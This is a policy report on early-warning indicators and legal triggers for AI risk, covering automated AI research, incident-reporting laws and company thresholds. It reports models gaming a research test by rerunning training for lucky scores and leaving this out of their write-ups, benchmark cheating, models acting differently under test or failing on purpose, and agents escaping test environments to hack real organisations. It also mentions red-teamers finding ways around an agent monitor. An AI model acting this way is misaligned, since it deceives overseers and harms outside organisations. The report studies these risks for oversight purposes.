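Automated AI research deserves the most attention because it could reduce how much warning every other indicator gives. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI research. They claimed that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks. Fist and colleagues examined the evidence for both claims.

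Some evidence supports the claim about automation. Models are improving quickly at software engineering, and Anthropic's models now beat people at speeding up AI training when both have the same amount of time. The evidence is weaker for research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth trying. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent and two human researchers by 23 percent, in five to seven days. However, that problem came with a score for the models to raise, which much research lacks.

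It was less clear whether all this had made AI improve faster overall. Anthropic's tests showed faster growth beginning with its Mythos models, but Epoch's index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Fist and colleagues left the question open, and thought that even full automation might only keep progress on its existing trend, for example if data ran short.

METR's study has since added evidence for a speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up.

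The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a single jump followed by the old rate of growth could explain the public models' scores, but not once unreleased internal models are included. If so, a government that relies on public scores will be late to notice a speed-up.

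Another reason to expect a late signal is that AI would have to multiply researchers' work several times over to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra (2026) estimates the multiple in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If progress used to come equally from more computing power and better algorithms, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' work and computers for experiments matter equally to finding better algorithms, so a threefold speed-up with the same computers takes nine times as much work. Cotra's own range is four to nine times at first and perhaps ten by now, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner.

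The same model shows how weak the early signs would be. If AI only doubled the work that researchers got done, algorithms would improve about 40 percent faster and overall progress would speed up by about 20 percent. That could easily disappear in the noise of a benchmark trend. A direct measure of how much AI contributes to research should give an earlier warning, but every direct measure so far has a serious problem:

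- Staff can estimate how much faster they work. Anthropic's employees informally report a twelvefold gain, according to Cotra. But METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because it was small and people are bad at such estimates.
- Companies can count code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer the pace of Anthropic's research from its rising code output but noted that colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. When code becomes almost free, engineers may write far more of it without discovering anything sooner.
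- Researchers can run trials with and without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that its own trial had become unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.
- Companies can estimate who makes the decisions. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of work, but the result depends on what Anthropic counts as a decision.

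### Can a model invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's attempt to measure whether AI can do a whole research project alone. The test was based on a real discovery, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper that introduced it. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours on AI chips, without internet access, and asked it to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

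Neither model came close to the human method's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of it on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task. It also seemed to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that lucky results would raise their scores, and they mentioned this in their write-ups only in passing or not at all.

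Two newer models had probably read the original paper during training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which its output didn't mention. The test therefore stops measuring invention once models have learned the answer, and a government that used it would need a new discovery for every generation of models. The test also covers only one technique, which is a small sample, although Prime Intellect, an AI company, found no fundamentally new method in 153 research runs by 18 models.

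These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. AI can greatly speed up people who choose the ideas and check the results, even if it can't run a good project without them. METR also found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. For loss of control, when people stop being needed may matter more than how fast research moves, so a checklist should track both.

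### Thresholds for automated AI research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two thresholds after a workshop with 20 participants from several countries. A company crosses Threshold One when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers would. The paper recommends that by then the company should understand how its AI systems are trained and tested, and be able to catch agents that misuse its computers.

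The threshold that Clymer and colleagues proposed is met, roughly, when AI more than doubles the work that researchers get done. If the gain is even half of Cotra's tenfold estimate, Anthropic has passed this threshold less than two years after it was proposed. Clymer and colleagues had warned that most of the necessary safety practices would take more than two years to prepare.

Threshold Two concerns AI agents that could improve themselves or other systems to a catastrophic level. It has four conditions:

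- They could do it quickly, for instance within a year.
- The resulting abilities could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- They would need less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.
- They would need only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills.

Clymer and colleagues want companies, by this point, to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks and to protect their models from theft by the most capable attackers. They propose no metric for Threshold Two because nobody can reliably predict whether fast improvement will continue for more than a year. They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", which is fair, since an official could not observe either threshold directly.

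IFP's version of pacing comes closer to a trigger. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines with advice from companies and outside experts. These would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

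This plan lets people who disagree about whether AI will speed up agree on what to do if it does. But IFP suggests no values for the thresholds, and crossing one would only lead officials to consider the shift. IFP also opposes legally requiring companies to publish most of the measurements the thresholds would need, so a company close to a threshold could stop sharing its data. Requiring companies to report the measurements confidentially to the government would close that gap and still protect trade secrets.

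Anthropic already has a threshold for automated research, but it has proved hard to apply. Cotra explains that the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

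On 9 November Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. But a government trigger with the same wording could have fired in July, in November or not at all, depending on who interpreted it.

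### Incidents and security breaches

Regulators and public archives count AI incidents and near misses, but there is no reliable worldwide figure. A rising count may mean more danger or just better reporting, and a company that hides its near misses will look safer than one that admits them. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Counts also rise only after something has gone wrong, although a cluster of near misses can warn of something worse.

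Security breaches at developers have the same reporting problem, and once a thief has copied a model, a government has no time left to prepare. Security tests can reveal weaknesses before a theft. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for ways around the system that monitors its AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities and that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems. A government could require similar tests every few months and treat a failure as a warning.

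### What spoils an indicator

Tests stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent on SWE-Bench, a popular programming test. The remaining points may reflect mistakes in the test itself, much as about 6 percent of the labels in one well-known set of images are wrong or ambiguous. METR warned that Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated. Researchers can write harder tests, but then they have to connect the new scores to the old ones. Many tests are also poorly made. Epoch reviewed eight in October and verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

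Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, warned in December 2026 that this is one reason AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. A model could also hide a dangerous skill by failing on purpose. Officials should therefore compare test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

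Much of the best data belongs to the developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, the evidence could help competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work. METR had unusually good access, but it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. A government with a legal right to the data would not face that risk.

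Companies write their own thresholds and can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. A government can copy the wording it wants into its own rule, with a date, so that the trigger stays the same if the company later changes its policy.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Companies currently want high scores because they attract customers, and models sometimes cheat to get them. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation that GPT-5.6 Sol does this. If a high score could halt a release, companies would have a reason to want low scores, and could get them by giving the model less time or fewer tools during the test. Outside testers should therefore choose the test conditions and keep some questions secret.

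### One indicator or a panel

A panel of several indicators can reduce both misses and false alarms. The table is based on five hypothetical indicators with independent errors. Each detects a real danger 60 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time.

| Rule for acting | Real dangers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of the five | 99% | 41% |
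| At least two of the five | 91% | 8% |

Requiring two warnings out of five can produce both fewer false alarms and fewer missed warnings than relying on a single indicator. The advantage shrinks if the indicators tend to be wrong at the same time. To check whether AI progress had sped up, Epoch AI used four measures, including its own index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. These work well for studying general progress, but some of them depend on similar tests and so could be wrong together. An emergency panel could add a security exercise and reports of misuse.

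A panel of several indicators is also harder for a company to game. But it gives officials an excuse for delay, because at least one number will nearly always be reassuring. The government should decide beforehand how many warnings are enough to require action and what happens if a reading is missing. A company's refusal to supply a reading could count as a warning.

### Triggers and reviews today

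The table applies the cost-loss rule loosely to the candidates, matching weaker indicators with cheaper actions.

| Indicator | Who takes the reading, and when | Likely lead time | Best use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers, before a large training run | Months before release | Trigger for notifying the government |
| Time horizon | METR, irregularly | Six to 14 months, with a threshold at a quarter of the danger level | Review |
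| Epoch index | Epoch AI, after major releases | Unknown, because no score marks danger | Review |
| Hacking tests | Developers and outside testers, around each release | Six to seven months until downloadable models catch up | Trigger for urgent patching |
| Biology tests | Developers and outside testers, around each release | Possibly none | Review by independent experts before release |
| AI's contribution to research | Developers, with rare outside checks | Possibly months | Review with access to internal data |
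| Incident and near-miss counts | Regulators and archives, as reports arrive | Short or none | Review |
| Confirmed theft or escape of a model | Developers and cloud companies, at any time | Hours or days | Trigger for containment |

The strongest triggers in the table are based on a fact that somebody can confirm, such as a planned training run or a copy of a model on the wrong computers. None of the general measures of progress is good enough to justify halting a model automatically, but they could still start a review with a deadline. That would at least keep officials from noticing a trend and doing nothing.

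Automated AI research needs more than an occasional review, because a few companies hold the evidence and it may change within months. The law could give government experts two weeks to see the unredacted evidence whenever a developer tells investors that it has met its own threshold for automated research, as Anthropic did in November on the basis of the models it expected to build. This would still depend on the developer's honesty, so the experts should also have the right to check at regular intervals when no company has announced anything.

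## Triggers and plans that governments and companies have adopted

As of December 2026, the European Union, California and China have binding rules that make companies report some dangerous incidents, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements with AI developers, and Britain is still deciding what to require. Developers have also made their own commitments, which they can rewrite.

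### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a trigger based on training compute. Once training a general-purpose model has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, or the developer knows that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The law presumes such a model carries "systemic risk", meaning it could do large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

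A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. Outsiders estimate that Claude Mythos is at about a hundred times the threshold, so the presumption also covers many less dangerous models. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, although Parliament and the member states can object.

The Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 turns this into deadlines, which start when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

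- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights.

The five-day category matters most for loss of control, because it covers an escaped model that has not yet hurt anyone. But five days is a long time for a model that can copy itself, and Wasil and colleagues allowed only 48 hours for the first steps.

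The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed, though Meta refused in 2025 and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have the Act's basic duty to report.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A standing checklist needs legal powers like these, but the Commission does not have to use them when it receives an incident report.

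The Act does force a government decision for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power networks. Providers must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and infrastructure failures. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall if the risk is serious. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements. In practice, this delays the seven-day rule as well, to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

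### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

- Somebody steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
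- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind of incident doesn't require any harm, but deception in tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

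Developers therefore have different duties under the EU and California rules. If someone stole a model's weights but had not yet used them, the theft would trigger the Code's five-day deadline but would not meet California's first condition. But California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send its emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

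The emergency office must review the incident reports and, from 2027, publish an anonymised annual summary. It may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law doesn't require it to act on the dangers reported. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. Another state department recommends updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass them, so the compute threshold is slower to change than the EU's.

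New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely. The main difference is that New York requires faster reporting. A large developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has determined, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

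### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order for US federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI" in their documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The government's testing body, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

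Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, but the federal government's use of the term also covers ordinary AI products. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Existing legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. A trigger for several agencies should define the systems it covers rather than rely on either name.

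### A secret threshold for voluntary reviews

The federal government began by signing agreements with individual companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which created a more general arrangement.

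Under the order, agencies develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence, decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

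A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days may be enough to fix urgent software flaws that the model finds, but it is far too little time to hire specialists or pass a law, so those preparations have to start before a model reaches review.

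At a White House meeting in August, the leading companies agreed to a framework for the reviews. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish it. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to score just below the threshold. But outsiders can't count the framework's misses and false alarms, which researchers were able to do for the health regulations and the bank rules.

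The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before officials make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on the developers for money. Their assessment would add time to a review that lasts a month at most, but the delay seems worthwhile for a second opinion on a classified test.

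Other parts of the order don't depend on a threshold. It told agencies to strengthen their own cyber defences and gave them 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that would find software flaws and coordinate patches. It also told them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. These measures are also useful against human hackers, so officials had no reason to wait for a warning about a particular model.

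### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's parent company signed an accord on safety. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Some companies were already doing part of this.

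The accord is voluntary. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would police each other. Critics interviewed by the Associated Press doubted that self-policing would be enough and called for legal liability and regulation. The accord suggests that lawmakers might eventually turn its steps into law.

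Regular audits could find a broken alarm or an untrained team before an emergency. But the promises contain no trigger, meaning a test result or incident that would require a company to stop a model or call the government.

### Federal advice on AI agents that break their limits

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). In October, the federal standards institute (NIST), the NSA and the federal civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

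They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break the limits its operator set on the task or weaken human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. These definitions would cover many more early warnings than California's law does.

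If an agent misbehaves because a hacker inserted instructions into its data, the three agencies count its actions as instructed, so the hacking is not in itself a control incident. This distinction is awkward in an emergency because a company may not know the cause in the first hours. Its containment steps should therefore be the same whether or not the agent was hacked, as in the draft entry for a self-copying model.

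NIST, NSA and CISA recommend ten practices to companies, from limiting what agents can reach to sharing information publicly. The practices include notifying the government and shutting down undesired activity. The agencies say companies should build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly and write a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with automatic enforcement. This policy comes close to a standing checklist, but the company owns it and chooses the scenarios.

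The guidance is less specific about severity. It mentions factors such as what the agent did and how badly it affected internal or external systems, but it leaves each company to set its own indicators and scores, and defers work on severity scores to the future. Until there is a common scale, one company's grade 2 could be another's grade 4, and an official who received reports from both would have trouble deciding which to deal with first.

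Johnson reports that the guidance also asks senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project after hearing the risks. It warns companies not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, had told Congress that same month that companies were doing almost exactly that because the agents produce too much data for people to read. The guidance's ten practices are all voluntary.

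### Cyber rules and the missing AI plan

The US federal government has had a severity scale for cyberattacks since 2016. It runs from 0, for an unsubstantiated or inconsequential event, to 5, for an imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives. An incident at level 3 or above is "significant", meaning it is likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as public safety, the economy or national security.

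A 2016 presidential directive sets out what federal agencies must do about incidents of this grade and who is responsible. If a significant incident hits a company listed as especially critical, federal agencies must form a joint coordination group. In other cases, senior White House officials can order one, or two agencies can request one. The FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims, and the intelligence agencies provide intelligence support. The directive doesn't specify which measures the group should choose, but it does establish who should take part before a crisis begins.

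An AI-enabled attack would fit this scale without change. A model secretly running on rented computers might rank low, because the scale measures the effects of an incident.

Incident reporting requirements are patchier. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require federal civilian agencies to notify and consult CISA about security incidents, normally within an hour of confirming them. A 2022 law will extend compulsory reporting to private operators of critical infrastructure. They will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed the legal deadline for the detailed rule, and then the September target. The rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands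 Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), so the duty to report does not yet apply to these operators.

The federal government has not published an emergency plan specifically for AI. The nearest equivalents are the cyber directive and the October practices. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents, where more than 400 participants discussed gaps in preparedness and who should be responsible for what. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes updating NIST's guidelines for responding to cyber incidents and clarifying how developers, the businesses that deploy their models and users should coordinate. A classified plan may exist, but it would be of little use to developers or hospitals that did not know about it.

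### Britain

Britain's Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 that the government would consider how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). As introduced in 2025, the bill would require operators of essential services and some of their suppliers to give first notice of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours.

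The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are also studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than governments are used to. It has not yet settled the definitions, the deadlines or who is responsible. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system whose risks they can't adequately control. His instruction works like an if-then rule, but the announcement gave no official the power to enforce it.

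Two other British documents, the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment and the National Risk Register, are more useful for preparation than for response. The register is the public version of the government's secret risk assessment, and it estimates the likelihood of malicious attacks over two years and of accidents and natural hazards over five. It therefore gives little weight to attacks that would need a much better AI model than today's, even if preparing for them would take longer than two years. The government also publishes a separate analysis of chronic risks, including AI, but slow-moving problems need different plans from sudden ones.

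### China

China's national emergency plan, which covers AI security, sorts emergencies into four grades by severity and leaves the details to more specialised plans. The standards committee's September 2025 guide supplies some of those details for AI, but companies don't have to follow it.

China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025, set compulsory reporting deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other network operators have four. Regulators must then report the most serious cases to the national level, some within half an hour. These deadlines are far shorter than the EU's or California's. The rules cover damage to networks and data, so they would apply if a model broke into a power company's systems but not if it had only deceived its developer. Very short deadlines may also produce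 reports with little information, because a company may know almost nothing after an hour.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so an alert might not reach the two governments that could do most about an incident.

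Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but no country has to respond.

### If-then commitments by companies

AI developers adopted triggers before most governments did. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, based on an idea from the group that became METR. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

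Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described the general approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice in making a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has that ability, its developer must keep users from easily getting such help, and must delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about whether a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so he was not neutral, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting any particular developer.

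At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies by December 2025. Some of these policies allow exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 version, for instance, allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

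In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that the science of testing models was too uncertain to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no developer could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and it still foresees a delay in some circumstances, such as when it is leading the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

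Painter, who had seen an early draft, told *Time* that the change showed how far methods for assessing and reducing risk had fallen behind the models. He welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without firm thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

Kaplan's reason is serious, because a pause by one company might only let a less careful rival take the lead. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise in 2023. Economists would call the commitment time-inconsistent, since it was easy to make while the threshold was distant and became harder to keep as the models improved. Other companies' promises to pause deserve the same doubt, especially if nobody outside the company can enforce them.

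California's law makes these policies partly enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and explain any material change within 30 days of making it. The state can therefore penalise a company for ignoring its own trigger, but not for removing the trigger and publishing a reason.

### Who has to act

The table compares the main rules and commitments.

| Rule | Trigger | Required or promised action | Deadline | Who acts | Binding? |
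|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute rule | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission | Two weeks | Developer | Yes |
| EU incident rule for the largest models | Serious incident | Report to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Developer | The duty is, the Code's deadlines are not |
| EU high-risk rule | Serious incident | Report, then "appropriate measures" | 2 to 15 days, then seven days | Provider, then national authority | Yes, but postponed in practice |
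| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Report to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Developer | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Report to the state | 72 hours | Large developer | From 1 January 2027 |
| US Order 14409 | The NSA designates a model | Give the government early access | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Developer | No |
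| US accord | None | Controls and audits | None | Companies | No |
| US October practices | Control incident or near miss | Contain it, notify the government | No binding deadline | Developer | No |
| US cyber directive | Significant cyber incident | Form a coordination group | None fixed | Federal agencies | Yes, in some cases |
| China's cyber rules | Serious network incident | Report, then pass the gravest cases up | One or four hours for operators | Operator, then regulators | Yes |
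| Paris Call | Serious incident | Share an alert | None | Signatories | No |
| Company frameworks | Dangerous ability in a model | Add safeguards or delay | Varies | Developer | Partly, in California |

Most of the triggers on this list require a report, and usually no further action. Only the EU's high-risk rule requires a public authority to take measures against a dangerous AI system. Developers of high-risk systems won't have to comply with that rule for at least another year. The US cyber directive brings officials together but leaves the decision to them. The NSA's designation is a government decision, but the developer can decline the review that follows.

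Reports are still worth having because officials could not respond without them, and a record of incidents would help officials set better thresholds later. But American bank supervisors had early warnings about most of the banks that failed and often did little in response.

A legislature could fix part of this with a short amendment requiring the office that receives an urgent report to decide within a day whether to investigate, warn other agencies, ask the developer to suspend the model, or do nothing. The office would also have to record its reasons. Officials could no longer leave the report unread, but they would keep their discretion over how to respond.

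## Testing the triggers against real AI incidents

Most rules that governments have adopted apply only once an event meets a legal definition. Gomez and colleagues examined whether such definitions cover the incidents that matter. They wrote their own criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten recent cases. In July 2026, after they had finished, AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests at OpenAI and at Britain's AI Security Institute, and no law clearly required anyone to report either incident.

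### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues began with 27 features that officials might consider, such as how many countries an incident affects. They kept those that recurred in existing rules for AI, health, finance and other fields, and merged or dropped the rest. An official would consider the remaining eight criteria in this order:

1. Causation: did AI help cause the incident, and how sure is the official?
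2. Scope: does an existing law exclude this kind of incident, such as a military one?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. Harm: what kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
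6. Spread: does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. Irreversibility: has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident gets "escalate", which means that countries need to coordinate, if it either meets the third criterion or both causes severe harm and needs international containment. A less serious incident gets "alert" if it is a revealing near miss or matters to other countries, which might then share information or offer help. The rest get "discard", although they may still need a national response.

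| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A group linked to China used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent | Escalate |
| Many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news written with AI | Escalate |
| More than 280 pro-Kremlin websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
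| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's army reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

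The ricin plot was marked "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. That was reasonable at the time, but investigators might find a chat log a month later, so officials should reassess such cases when they learn more. The school shooting failed the first criterion because AI didn't cause the attack. But OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, and the alleged mistake was failing to pass on a warning. A government would need a separate rule for such failures.

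### An easy case and a hard one

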